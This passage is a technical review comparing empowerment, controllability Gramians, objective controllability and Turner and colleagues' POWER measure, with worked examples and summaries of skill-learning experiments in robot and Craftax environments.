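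The theorems also require finite numbers of states, actions and skills, which excludes many standard robot benchmarks, where positions and speeds vary continuously. In those benchmarks, the count of reachable states is no longer meaningful, and neither is the 1/N_s that separates success from control. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues expect that the connection between success and control would still hold under suitable continuity assumptions, but that the connection to skill learning may need stronger ones.

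## What changes when states are continuous?

A drone's speed and a robot arm's joint angles can take any value in a range, so nobody can count the states such a machine could reach. Control engineers dealt with systems like these long before anyone proposed empowerment. Under their definition, which Rudolf Kalman formalised around 1960, a system is controllable if some input can drive it from any state to any other.

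### From a yes or no to an amount of energy

In a linear system, the next state is

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ,

where x is a list of n numbers and u is the input. The matrix A describes what the system does by itself, and B describes what the input adds. Kalman's test puts B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side in one matrix. The system is controllable exactly when this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its columns point in independent directions. Each column describes where a push ends up after a certain number of further steps, so the test checks whether pushes at different times can together move the state in every direction.

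A cart on a track passes the rank test. Its state is its position and velocity, and each step adds the velocity to the position and the push to the velocity. B is then (0, 1) and AB is (1, 1), which point in different directions, so the rank is 2. Starting from rest, a push of 1 followed by a push of −1 moves the cart one unit and stops it there.

Two identical rooms that share one heating and cooling unit fail the rank condition. The state is the two rooms' temperatures relative to outdoors. Each room keeps half of its difference from outdoors at every step, and the unit adds the same amount to both. B is (1, 1) and AB is (0.5, 0.5), so the matrix [B, AB] has rank 1 instead of the required 2. The unit can set the average temperature, but the gap between the rooms halves at every step whatever the unit does.

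If the second room has slightly better insulation and keeps 51% instead of 50%, AB becomes (0.5, 0.51) and the system passes, but little has changed in practice. To warm the first room by one degree in two steps without changing the second, the unit has to cool both rooms by 100 degrees and then heat them by 51.

The controllability Gramian measures this difficulty. Over K steps it is the matrix

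W = Σ AⁱB(AⁱB)ᵀ, summed over i = 0, …, K−1,

and the least energy that takes the system from zero to a state x is xᵀW⁻¹x, where energy means the sum of the squared inputs. Warming both rooms by one degree takes 1 unit of energy, and warming only the first takes 12,601. If the second room kept 80% of its heat, warming only the first would take 18.2. Time helps too. Moving the cart one unit and stopping it takes 2 units of energy in two steps but only 0.5 in three, because the cart can coast in between. *A Controllability Gramain Shaping with LMI Constraints under Bures–Wasserstein Distance* (2026) gives the same energy formula for stable systems in continuous time with no deadline. In an unstable system, the Gramian without a deadline is infinite.

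Moving the state one unit along an eigenvector of the Gramian W takes at least 1/ω of input energy, where ω is the corresponding eigenvalue and is positive. If an eigenvalue is zero, no input can move the state in that direction, so W also shows whether the system is controllable in Kalman's sense.

### Empowerment with Gaussian noise

Neither the test nor the Gramian accounts for noise. Empowerment does, but Salge and colleagues noted in 2013 that there was no known formula for the capacity of a general continuous channel. There is one for linear systems with Gaussian noise.

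Suppose the state is a single number, and the next state is the current one times a constant, plus b times the input, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The mean square of the input may be at most P. Some limit is necessary because an agent could otherwise space its inputs so far apart that the noise no longer mattered. Once the input is known, only the noise is uncertain, and the most varied outcome comes from a Gaussian input that uses all of P. The difference between the two entropies is

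E = ½ log₂(1 + b²P/σ²).

With b = P = 1, empowerment is 0.5 bits at σ² = 1, 3.33 bits at σ² = 0.01 and 9.97 bits at σ² = 0.000001. It grows without limit as the noise vanishes.

With several directions, the agent has to divide its power among them. Each direction has its own noise variance σᵢ² and its own gain gᵢ, which is how far a unit input moves the state. The best division is

Pᵢ = max(0, μ − σᵢ²/gᵢ²),

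where μ is whatever number makes the Pᵢ add up to P. Engineers call this water-filling. The ratio σᵢ²/gᵢ² is the height of the floor in one part of a tank, P is the amount of water, and μ is the level the water reaches.

If the floors are at 1 and 4, all the power goes to the first direction when the total is 3 or less. A total of 5 is split into 4 for the first direction and 1 for the second. This gives 1.32 bits, compared with 1.29 if all the power went to the first direction and 1.25 if it were split evenly. A poor direction may get no power, just as a poor action may get no probability in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

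Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, connect water-filling to the Gramian. The simplest version has K steps and equal, independent noise on every component of the final state. The directions are then the eigenvectors of W, and

E = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + ωᵢPᵢ/σ²),

where the Pᵢ add up to the average energy available for the whole input sequence. Since ωᵢPᵢ is the square of the distance that energy Pᵢ can move the state in direction i, each term compares that distance with the noise.

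For the two rooms, with two steps, an energy budget of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01 in each temperature, the three approaches give:

| second room keeps | controllable? | energy to warm only the first room | empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | no | impossible | 3.99 |
| 51% | yes | 12,601 | 3.99 |
| 80% | yes | 18.2 | 4.31 |

Kalman's test separates the first system from the other two. Empowerment separates the last system from the first two, because at 51% the gap between the rooms is so hard to change that water-filling allocates no energy to it. The budget would have to exceed about 251 before the gap received any.

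Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby work in continuous time, where noise also enters over time and passes through the system. An input signal can vary over time in infinitely many ways, but only n patterns matter for each input, one for each eigenvector of that input's Gramian. The noise can make the directions depend on one another, so the method repeats the water-filling until the power allocation converges.

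In their simulations of three stable systems, empowerment peaked at a particular horizon, and they suggest that a system's own dynamics can determine which horizon to use. But the peak depends partly on their sensor model, in which noise variance grows in proportion to the horizon and eventually drives empowerment to zero. With a perfect sensor, empowerment instead approaches a finite limit as the horizon lengthens, even in systems where every disturbance grows, because the system amplifies process noise along with the input.

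### Why the starting state drops out, and how it returns

The one-dimensional formula doesn't contain the current state. In a linear system, changing the starting state shifts every outcome by the same amount, and this doesn't affect how well an observer can tell the inputs apart. Empowerment is therefore the same in every state, so an agent that seeks it has no reason to move.

Empowerment differs between states because of walls, limits and non-linear behaviour. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) handles non-linear systems by approximating them separately for each starting state. The method follows the path the system would take without input, measures how strongly small inputs along the way would change the outcome, and applies water-filling to the result. A small early push to a pendulum grows into a large difference later if the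 pendulum is near upright, but has much less effect if it is hanging down. A controller that seeks higher empowerment therefore balances the pendulum upright without being rewarded for it.

This approximation describes only the options close to doing nothing. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the effect of small changes to the input sequence that the controller is considering. With empowerment as its only objective, the paper's simulated hopping robot got up after a fall and settled into a crouch, which was more controllable than standing straight.

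### Infinite empowerment and its repairs

Many simulators have no noise, and for these the Gaussian formula gives infinity. Salge and colleagues explain that this comes from having continuous values without noise, not from the formula itself. A real number has infinitely many digits, so an agent that can set a position exactly could send a message of any length in a single move to a sensor that can read it exactly. Every state with any control over a continuous outcome then has infinite empowerment, so the measure can't rank them.

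If the agent has finitely many actions, empowerment stays finite but is just as useless. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, point out that in a noiseless continuous system, different actions nearly always lead to at least slightly different states. Empowerment then equals the logarithm of the number of action sequences, whatever state the agent is in.

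They solve this by adding a little Gaussian noise, which they interpret as the limited precision of the robot's actions or sensors. Chung and colleagues do the same. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, add the noise inside a neural network that turns camera images into a short list of numbers. For the pendulum, the resulting map of empowerment looked much like one computed from the true equations. But the noise has a variance of 1 in the network's own units, so the empowerment value in bits has no fixed physical meaning.

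The amount of noise can change which state comes out on top. Suppose a robot arm can adopt one of two postures. In the stretched posture, a unit input moves the hand 10 units, but only along one line. In the bent posture, it moves the hand 1 unit in either of two directions. With a power of 1:

| noise variance | stretched posture (bits) | bent posture (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 5.67 |
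| 0.0001 | 9.97 | 12.29 |

The ranking of the two postures switches at a noise variance of about 0.0025. When the noise is small, halving its standard deviation adds one bit for every direction the agent can control, so the bent posture gains two bits and the stretched one gains one. When the noise is small enough, the posture with more controllable directions ranks higher. For a linear system, the number of controllable directions is the rank in Kalman's test.

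A second fix is to divide the outcome into cells of a fixed size and measure only which cell the agent ends up in. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, call this ε-empowerment, where ε is the resolution. They require comparisons between systems to report the resolution and use the same one for every system. They also recommend reporting empowerment as a curve over energy budgets, since it also depends on the budget. Even then, a high value may not be very useful. Ji, Levine and colleagues prove that in continuous systems, unbounded empowerment can come with arbitrarily little ability to adapt to a reward.

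### The volume an agent can reach

The third repair needs neither noise nor cells. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, start from mutual information in the form H(S′) − H(S′|A). Without noise, the second term is minus infinity, which is what makes empowerment infinite. With a little noise, the same in every state, it is a constant and can't affect the ranking. They therefore drop it and keep the first term. As with countable states, an even spread over everything the agent can reach makes this term largest, which gives

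E_T(x) = log(volume of the states reachable from x at time T without a collision).

The step from noise to volume is presented as exact, but it is an approximation that requires the noise to be small compared with the reachable region. Volume also fails to measure the hand's range in the stretched posture, where the hand can reach only points on a line. A line has zero area, so the score is minus infinity however long the line is. Changing units from metres to centimetres adds the same constant to every state's score, so the ranking doesn't change.

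To estimate the volume, the program simulates random input sequences from the current state. It draws the smallest convex shape around all the final positions, then subtracts similar shapes around clusters of positions from runs that hit something. The estimate depends on speed as well as position, since a drone flying fast towards a wall can safely reach fewer places than one hovering at the same spot. Daubt and Redder suggest setting T to the time the machine needs to stop from full speed. If T is much longer, every simulated run may end in a collision, and if it is much shorter, the obstacles barely affect the estimate.

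They multiply an ordinary navigation reward, which rises as the agent approaches its target, by log(c × volume). This factor turns negative when the free volume falls below 1/c, so a smaller c makes the agent more cautious. (The paper gives the threshold as c, which doesn't match its formula.)

The first test was a maze in which a ball could take a short, narrow path or a longer, wide one. The agent with the ordinary reward learned to take the narrow path and collided more often, while the agent with the volume term took the wide one. The second test used a simulated drone that had to pass obstacles whose width and position changed from run to run. Over 100 maps, the results were:

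| | reached the target | average time to clear the obstacle (s) |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary reward | 82% | 6.56 |
| volume term, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 |
| volume term, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 |
| volume term, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 |

The most cautious drone also spent 86% less time within 10 cm of an obstacle than the drone with the ordinary reward. The gap between eighteen failures and one is too large for the choice of maps to explain, though luck in training could have contributed. The ordinary reward was a weak baseline because it discouraged collisions only by ending the run. Daubt and Redder didn't test a simple penalty for flying close to walls or any established method for safe control, and they didn't test on a real drone. The results support using reachable volume as a safety signal, but they don't establish that it works better than simpler signals.

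### Goals with a tolerance

In continuous systems, empowerment fails as a measure when there is no noise, and objective controllability fails when there is noise. Without noise, an agent can hit any reachable point exactly, so if goals are spread evenly over a region, the agent's best success rate is the share of the region's volume it can reach. The logarithm of this share differs from the C-STEP score only by a constant, so the two measures still rank states identically, as they do when states are discrete.

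With continuous noise, the chance of landing on an exact point is zero. So J* and C* would be zero everywhere under the exact-timing and persistent-goal criteria of Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, however precisely the agent can steer.

Practical tasks avoid this by allowing a tolerance. For instance, Chung and colleagues count their pendulum as upright if its angle is within 0.1 radians of vertical. The effect of a tolerance on the comparison with empowerment is easiest to see in one dimension.

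Suppose a robot has to place a parcel at a random point along a 10-metre belt and succeeds if the parcel lands within a distance r of that point. From the narrow station, it can aim anywhere along one metre, with a Gaussian error of 1 cm. From the wide station, it can aim anywhere along four metres, with an error of 5 cm. Wherever a parcel lands (as long as it isn't at the very end of the belt), it is close enough for a share 2r/10 of all possible goals, with r in metres. That share plays the part of 1/N_s, so J = C + 2r/10. The highest C is the share of the belt the robot can aim at, times the chance that its error is smaller than r:

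| tolerance r | C*, narrow station | C*, wide station |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.100 | 0.382 |
| 1 cm | 0.068 | 0.063 |
| 1 mm | 0.0080 | 0.0064 |

Under C*, the wide station is better when the tolerance is above about 1.2 cm, and the narrow one is better below that. Empowerment, computed from the exact landing point, is about 4.6 bits at the narrow station and 4.3 at the wide one, so it ranks the stations the same way as C* only at the stricter tolerances.

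The two measures disagree at 10 cm because empowerment counts precision at the narrow station that the task doesn't need. If we divide the belt into 20 cm cells and record only which cell the parcel lands in, empowerment drops to about 2.5 bits at the narrow station and 4 at the wide one, and the wide station scores better on both measures. It is therefore best to choose the tolerance around a goal and the resolution of an outcome together.

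A belt divided into cells also has a finite number of outcomes. If the goals are cells too, C* again sets an upper limit on empowerment, and unreliable actions can again make the two measures give opposite rankings.

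## Does high empowerment mean readiness for tasks not yet known?

Salge and colleagues proposed empowerment as a proxy for preparedness. Their "AI Empowerment Hypothesis" holds that an agent that seeks empowerment, without being given a task, behaves in ways that help with a range of goals. They noted one clear exception, which is that the agent won't go to a state with low empowerment by itself, even if somebody wants it there.

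In 2013 the evidence consisted of demonstrations, such as agents that balanced a pole or found the middle of a maze. Salge and colleagues didn't consider it conclusive and warned that the hypothesis might be too general to test as it stood. Proving or refuting it first requires specifying which goals the "range" contains and how likely each one is.

Suppose every task is to reach a single target state, and each state is equally likely to be the target. C* then measures readiness by definition. Empowerment ranks states in the same order as C* if actions are deterministic and both measures are computed for the same step, but noise can reverse the order, as it did for rooms X and Y. Reinforcement learning usually allows a much wider set of tasks, in which a reward function gives every state a number and the agent collects the numbers of the states it visits.

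### Averaging over random rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure for such tasks. They wanted to know whether capable agents would tend to seek power whatever their objectives, and they took power to mean the ability to achieve many different goals. Their measure, POWER, draws a reward function R from a distribution D, lets the agent behave optimally for it, and averages the result:

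POWER_D(s,γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) E[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ].

Here V*_R(s) is the largest expected discounted reward the agent can collect from s, including the reward for s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not control where it starts. The factor 1−γ keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1.

Without R(s), the remaining rewards are γR(S₁) + γ²R(S₂) and so on, which gives

POWER_D(s,γ) = E_R[ max over π of (1−γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹ E R(S_t) ], summed over t = 1, 2, 3, …

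Now suppose that R is 1 in a single goal state and 0 everywhere else. The quantity inside the outer average is then the best score under Pe(γ), the criterion that rewards every visit to the goal. If the goal is equally likely to be any state, the average is J*. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues proved that J = C + 1/N_s under this criterion, so

POWER(s,γ) = C*_Pe(s,γ) + 1/N_s.

For the three rooms with the sticky door and γ = 0.5, this gives 0.815 in the kitchen, 0.963 in the hall and 0.833 in the study. Objective controllability for persistent goals is therefore POWER for one particular reward distribution, minus the score an agent would get by luck.

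Turner and colleagues mostly illustrate POWER with a different distribution, in which each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave then has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With n such states, POWER is n/(n+1), so each extra state adds less than the one before, whereas each adds the same 1/N_s when the task is a single goal.

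This difference is enough to reverse the order of rooms X (two reliable actions) and Y (four actions that each work 60% of the time). Suppose the agent can't leave an outcome once it is there:

| | room X | room Y | Y overtakes X when its actions work |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, one goal state out of six | 0.333 | 0.400 | 50% of the time |
| POWER, independent rewards between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.640 | 67% |
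| POWER, independent normal rewards (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 0.564 | 0.480 | 66% |
| empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.40 | 81% |

With a single goal, the agent in X can't reach it four times in six. When every state has some reward, the better of X's two outcomes is usually quite good, so the agent loses more from Y's unreliable actions than from having only two outcomes in X. Empowerment ranks the rooms the same way as POWER for the two spread-out reward distributions, but not for the single goal. If Y's actions worked 75% of the time, the two measures would rank the rooms differently for all three distributions.

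Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the reward distribution. If the only state with a reward is a dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. They therefore ask which of two states has more POWER under most ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Suppose that, after relabelling states, the agent can do everything from s that it could do from s′. Then every reward distribution that gives s′ more POWER has a relabelled counterpart that gives s more, so s has more POWER under at least as many of the relabelled distributions as s′ does.

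A state with high POWER is a good place for an agent to wait until it learns its task, but the best route for that task may not pass through it. In one example, rewards are independent and between 0 and 1, and an agent can move to a state with a POWER of 3/4 or to one with 2/3. Moving to the state with more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3.

POWER also assumes that the agent can find the optimal policy. In that sense anyone has the power to win the lottery, because some choice of ticket wins. Turner and colleagues compare two states. In the first, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. In the second, which has an astronomical number of actions, one action leads to one final state, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. With rewards between 0 and 1, POWER is 0.667 in the first state and 0.75 in the second. But an agent that explores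 at random will almost never find the two rare actions, and without them the second state is worth only 0.5 to it. Turner and colleagues therefore define another version of POWER that uses the policies the agent actually knows. The two versions differ much as potential and effective empowerment do.

### Two objections to empowerment

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER suits Markov decision processes better than empowerment does. In the first of their two kinds of example, K-step empowerment never settles as K grows. Suppose an agent has to alternate between a hub and any one of four spokes. Starting from the hub, it can be in any of the four spokes after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 2 bits, but after an even number it is always back at the hub, so its empowerment is 0 bits. POWER does settle as γ approaches 1, and with a single goal drawn from the five states, it approaches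 0.5.

But the fixed deadline causes this alternation. Under exact timing, C* also alternates, between 0.6 and 0. Empowerment over the discounted future settles at 1 bit, provided the process always lasts at least one step. The example therefore supports discounting, whichever measure of control is used.

In the second example, two buildings each have a left and a right corridor and a left and a right room. Each corridor in the first building leads only to the room on its own side, while either corridor in the second leads to either room. The agent spends one step in a corridor and then stays in a room permanently. From the entrance, K-step empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings for every K, although the agent clearly has more choice in the second, where it can choose its route to each room.

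The extra choice matters when a task rewards being in the left corridor and being in the right room. In the first building the agent must give up one of these rewards, and in the second it can get both. With independent rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second.

If the task is a single goal, however, POWER is the same in both buildings, and so is C*. The choice of corridor makes no difference to an agent rewarded only in the right room. Empowerment over the discounted future also gives 1 bit in each building. Measuring information about the whole path separates the buildings, giving 1 bit for the first and 2 bits for the second. Turner and colleagues suggest a fix of this kind. The example shows that empowerment and objective controllability both miss the value of combining rewards when they are based on one future state.

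### Empowerment as the size of what an agent can reach

In October 2026, Ji, Levine and colleagues gave a partial answer to the hypothesis. They began with the older observation that high-empowerment states tend to be central, and looked for a geometry in which this is exactly true.

Each policy gives a probability distribution for the state in which the process stops. Let P(s) be the set of all the distributions that some policy can produce from s. Now choose a distribution q so that the farthest member of P(s) is as close to q as possible, measuring distance by relative entropy. Ji, Levine and colleagues prove that this smallest possible worst-case distance is the potential empowerment:

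E(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p‖q).

Empowerment is therefore the radius of the set of reachable futures, and q is the set's centre. When skills are chosen to maximise empowerment, every skill used lies at exactly this distance from q, at a corner of the set.

The scores in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm are distances of this kind, measured from the average result. In the hall, the three ordinary actions are all at the radius, 1.34 bits from the average, while the extra action "stumble", a random mixture of two other results, lies inside the set.

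The theorem justifies calling empowered states "central" only in a loose sense. The centre q is a distribution over outcomes, not the agent's position, so a state at the edge of a map would have a large radius if it contained a machine that could send the agent anywhere. In one of the paper's grid worlds, the agent can pick up a key that opens parts of the map. An agent seeking potential empowerment fetches the key before going to the middle of the room, because the middle is less useful without it.

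A second result expresses empowerment in terms of waiting times. Suppose the agent repeatedly tries to end up in a state s₊, starting each attempt from s and stopping at a random moment. On average, it needs 1/p(s₊) attempts if it picks a new skill at random each time, and 1/p(s₊|z) if it always uses skill z. Empowerment is the average difference between the logarithms of these two numbers, for the set of skills that makes this average largest. With four reliable exits and one step per attempt, the agent needs four attempts on average to reach a given exit by choosing skills at random and one with the right skill, so the empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

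Ji, Levine and colleagues use this result to explain why doorways score highly, since an agent in a doorway gains a lot by committing to one side. The equation rewrites mutual information and holds for every state, so the evidence about doorways comes from their calculations on grids. They used two eight-by-eight grids with internal walls, one with a doorway in the centre and one with a doorway in the corner. With γ = 0.5, empowerment was high at the doorway in the first grid, but in the middle of each half in the second. With γ = 0.95, it was high at the doorway in both grids.

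### A guaranteed minimum of adaptation

To connect empowerment with future tasks, Ji, Levine and colleagues assume that the agent has already learned a set of skills. It then receives a reward function r and picks the skill with the highest expected reward. They call the average result adaptation:

Ad(s) = E_r[ max over z of E[ r(S₊) | z ] ].

(The paper writes J for this, but J already means the goal-reaching value here.) Every state's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and, in the simplest case, variance N_s. No state is more likely than another to be valuable. An agent whose skills all have the same results has an adaptation of 0, because it can't respond to the reward.

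The variance is chosen so that the level of detail in the state description doesn't matter. If every state is split into two halves, and every skill visits both halves equally often, the reward for each half has twice the variance of the original state's reward, but the agent's total reward has the same distribution as before.

For any set of skills, Ji, Levine and colleagues prove that

Ad(s) ≥ 0.34 × I(Z;S₊),

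with the information in bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which makes the constant about 0.5.) The proof starts from the fact that the best skill does at least as well as the better of two options: one particular skill, or the average over all skills. With normal rewards, the benefit of having this choice is proportional to how far the skill's distribution is from the average. The skills can't carry much information unless some of them are far from it.

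The bound also applies to POWER. If the skills include an optimal one for every reward function, adaptation is γ times POWER for the same normal rewards. The two differ only in whether they include the starting state's reward, which is zero on average. A state with high potential empowerment therefore can't have very little POWER for these rewards, which confirms the hypothesis to a limited extent.

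High empowerment gives only limited assurance of readiness for unknown tasks, partly because the theorem's guarantee is weak. Suppose four exits are the only states that count and the agent can reach each with certainty. The theorem's lower bound on adaptation is 0.69, but the actual value is 2.06. With 16 exits, the bound is 1.37 and the actual value is 7.06. Ji, Levine and colleagues also found in their own tests that the bound was closest to the actual value when the agent had strong control over a few outcomes.

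The bound also does not rank states. Their counterexample compares a state with two reliable actions to one with three actions, each of which hits its target with probability 23/30. The first state has more information (1 bit against 0.57) but less adaptation (0.80 against 0.95). However, they set the variance of the rewards to the number of targets, which is 2 for the first state and 3 for the second. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 in both states, the first state also has slightly more adaptation, 0.564 against 0.550.

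The conclusion still holds if the three actions work 80% of the time. The second state then has an adaptation of 0.592 on the common scale, which is above 0.564, but its information is still only 0.66 bits. An agent that chose between the two states by empowerment would therefore choose the one that leaves it less ready.

### Rewards that don't treat all states alike

The guarantee fails altogether when some differences between states don't matter to the task. In a continuous space, for example, nearby states usually have similar rewards. Ji, Levine and colleagues show that any number of distinguishable skills can fit into an arbitrarily small region. Empowerment can then be as large as one likes, or infinite, even though all the skills earn almost the same return under every smooth reward.

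Suppose a robot arm at one workstation can move its hand to any of 1,024 marks inside a circle 1 cm across. At another workstation it can reach only two marks, a metre apart. Each movement takes one step, the hand then stays where it is, and γ is 0.9. The rewards change by at most 1 per metre.

| | empowerment (bits) | largest possible difference in reward between skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 marks within 1 cm | 9 | 0.009 |
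| two marks a metre apart | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The crowded workstation has ten times the empowerment, but choosing the right skill there can improve the reward by only a hundredth as much. Infinite empowerment doesn't explain this mismatch, because there are finitely many marks. The lower bound would still hold if every mark had an independent reward, but here neighbouring marks have nearly the same reward. C* would also rank the crowded workstation higher if each mark counted as a separate goal. Measuring goals and outcomes to the nearest 10 cm would correct both measures, provided the circle falls within one cell.

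The same failure can occur without any distances. Suppose a robot is locked in the hall with three lamps and can flip one of them or none. Its choices have four possible results, so its empowerment is 2 bits over one step. If every task depends only on which room the robot is in, all its skills earn the hall's reward, which averages zero, so its adaptation is 0. A robot in an open hall with reliable doors and no lamps has only 1.58 bits of empowerment, but its adaptation is 0.85 if each room's reward has a standard deviation of 1.

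Ji, Levine and colleagues prove that empowerment can be arbitrarily large while adaptation is exactly zero. They also show that, in less extreme cases, the guaranteed adaptation shrinks with the square root of the reward's variance in the direction where rewards vary least. If that variance is 1% of what the theorem assumes, the guaranteed adaptation falls to a tenth.

The vote among relabelled rewards has a similar weakness. Relabelling can turn a reward for being in the kitchen into a reward for one setting of the lamps, and the vote counts both equally. Turner and colleagues note that some relabelled versions may be much more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a sensible reward.

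Each measure therefore contains an assumption about what the agent will have to do:

| measure | assumption about the future task |
|---|---|
| empowerment | There is no task. The agent may use each skill as often as it likes, and what counts is how well the outcome identifies the skill. |
| C*, exact timing | The agent must be in one state at step K. Every state is equally likely to be the goal, and a near miss is worth nothing. |
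| C*, persistent goal | The agent must reach one state and hold it, preferably soon. Every state is equally likely to be the goal. |
| C*, opportunity window | The agent must visit one state before a deadline. Every state is equally likely to be the goal, and C* penalises visits to other possible goals on the way. |
| POWER | Every state has a reward, drawn from a distribution that someone chooses, and the agent responds optimally. |
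| adaptation | Every state has an independent normal reward, and the agent picks from skills it already has. |

An engineer who knows that a robot will mostly have to fetch things from the kitchen can build this into POWER through the rewards, or into C* through the goals. Empowerment can take account of it only through the choice of outcome variables. If an agent has finitely many states and its tasks treat them all alike, high empowerment guarantees some readiness, but it doesn't guarantee that the more empowered of two states is the better place to wait for a task.

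## What have experiments with learning agents shown?

Computing empowerment exactly requires the transition probabilities and a search over everything the agent could do. This is feasible for three rooms or a grid of 25 cells. In Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, the agent has 17 actions and observes 1,345 numbers at every step. There are about two trillion possible sequences of ten actions and far more policies, and an agent that seeks empowerment needs its value for every state it might visit. Experiments in such environments therefore use learned estimates, usually lower bounds.

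### Guessing the skill from the outcome

Suppose an agent in s₀ draws a skill z with probability p(z), follows it, and ends up in s₊. A neural network called a classifier sees s₀ and s₊ and assigns each skill a probability q(z|s₀,s₊) of being the one the agent used. However good or bad the network is,

I(Z;S₊|S₀ = s₀) ≥ E[ log₂ ( q(z|s₀,s₊) / p(z) ) ].

The shortfall is the average relative entropy between the true probabilities and the network's guesses, so a perfect classifier closes the gap.

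For example, suppose an agent has four equally likely skills, each always leading to a different exit. The true value is 2 bits. A classifier that gives the right skill a probability of 0.7 yields an estimate of log₂(0.7/0.25) = 1.49 bits, and an untrained one that gives every skill a probability of 0.25 yields 0 bits.

This makes a low estimate hard to interpret. An estimate of 0.64 bits could come from a perfect classifier and skills that reach their own exit only 70% of the time, ending at one of the other three at random otherwise. It could also come from skills that never fail and a classifier that gives the correct skill a probability of only 0.39. The agent may also not have learned good skills yet, in which case the estimate may be accurate for its current skills but far below what the state allows.

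A classifier can't list every skill label if the labels are points in a continuous space. Contrastive training instead gives the network an outcome and a batch of labels, only one of which produced the outcome. The network learns to score that label highest. With 1,024 labels in the batch, the standard estimate can't exceed log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, however much control the agent has.

Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende applied learned bounds to empowerment in 2015. In their method, VIM, a network predicts a whole sequence of actions from the states before and after it. In 2019, Felix Leibfried and colleagues proposed a principle that combines empowerment with ordinary reward. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) compared an agent rewarded for something like empowerment with one rewarded for gaining information. It found promising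 evidence that the empowerment-like reward also encourages exploration, but left open whether it could replace the reward for gaining information. Early demonstrations of agents that learn to seek empowerment used simple environments, where one wouldn't expect them to gather resources or build shelters.

### Seeking empowerment in larger environments

Ji, Lin and colleagues set out to test whether such behaviour appears in larger environments. Their method, SEE (Skills Estimate Empowerment), trains one policy to find states with high potential empowerment and a set of skills to measure it. Each training episode has two stages:

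1. The potential policy controls the agent for 100 steps.
2. The program draws a skill label at random, and the agent follows that skill for the rest of the episode (300 steps in the robot environments and 900 in Craftax).

A classifier learns to identify which skill the agent used from two states, the second reached a random time after the first. Its score becomes the reward for the skills, which encourages them to have distinguishable results. To estimate the potential empowerment of a state, SEE averages the value of eight randomly drawn skills that start there. This average is the reward for the potential policy, which therefore learns to go where the skills have the most varied results.

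The experiments cover four cases. Ant and AntSoccer use the same four-legged robot in a closed arena with a ball. The robot starts near the top right of the arena in Ant, and 80% of the way from there to the ball at the centre in AntSoccer. BuilderBench has a gripper and three cubes.

| | outcome variables | potential policy | skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | all 42 features of the state | walks to the centre of the arena | spread out across the arena |
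| AntSoccer | the ball's position | walks to the ball | kick the ball in different directions |
| BuilderBench | the cubes' positions | moves the gripper behind the cubes and keeps it there | knock the cubes in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic | the agent's inventory (12 features) | gathers materials, builds a crafting table and makes tools | mine, build and make more tools |

Both potential policies take the robot towards the middle of the arena, because the ball starts at the centre in AntSoccer. The skills differ more, moving the robot around in Ant and the ball in AntSoccer, as expected from the outcome variables. In Craftax, Ji, Lin and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could otherwise gain empowerment from a skill that lowers its health.

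The Craftax agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode without receiving any reward for them. Ji, Lin and colleagues compare this with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explores without external rewards. The size of that advantage is uncertain because they give the training length as one billion steps in the text but two billion in their list of settings. The step count also excludes the extra simulation used to train the classifier, which adds 0.9 steps for every step counted.

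The choice of outcome probably helped too. Many of the achievements consist of collecting or making things, which an agent that seeks control over its inventory already tends to do. The result shows that empowerment can drive complex behaviour once someone has picked suitable variables, but not that an agent would find the same behaviour if empowerment were measured over every variable.

The choice of variables less easily explains some of the agent's other behavior. It avoided and killed zombies and skeletons, as expected from Klyubin and his colleagues' argument about predators, since a dead agent can't change its inventory. Early in training it also enclosed itself in a "house" of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting. These observations come from selected episodes, although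 Ji, Lin and colleagues show examples of building from all five training runs.

### Closed-loop skills or better estimates?

In the robot environments, the comparison includes two methods that estimate open-loop empowerment, in which the agent fixes its actions in advance. VIM uses sequences of 30 actions, and LatentGCE uses sequences of 100. LatentGCE learns a simplified model of the environment in which actions have linear effects and the noise is Gaussian, so empowerment can be calculated with a formula.

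VIM and LatentGCE both did much worse than SEE. In Ant, the robot hardly moved with either method. In AntSoccer, it hardly moved with VIM and only sometimes reached the ball with LatentGCE. In BuilderBench, the gripper disturbed the cubes with both methods but didn't stay near them.

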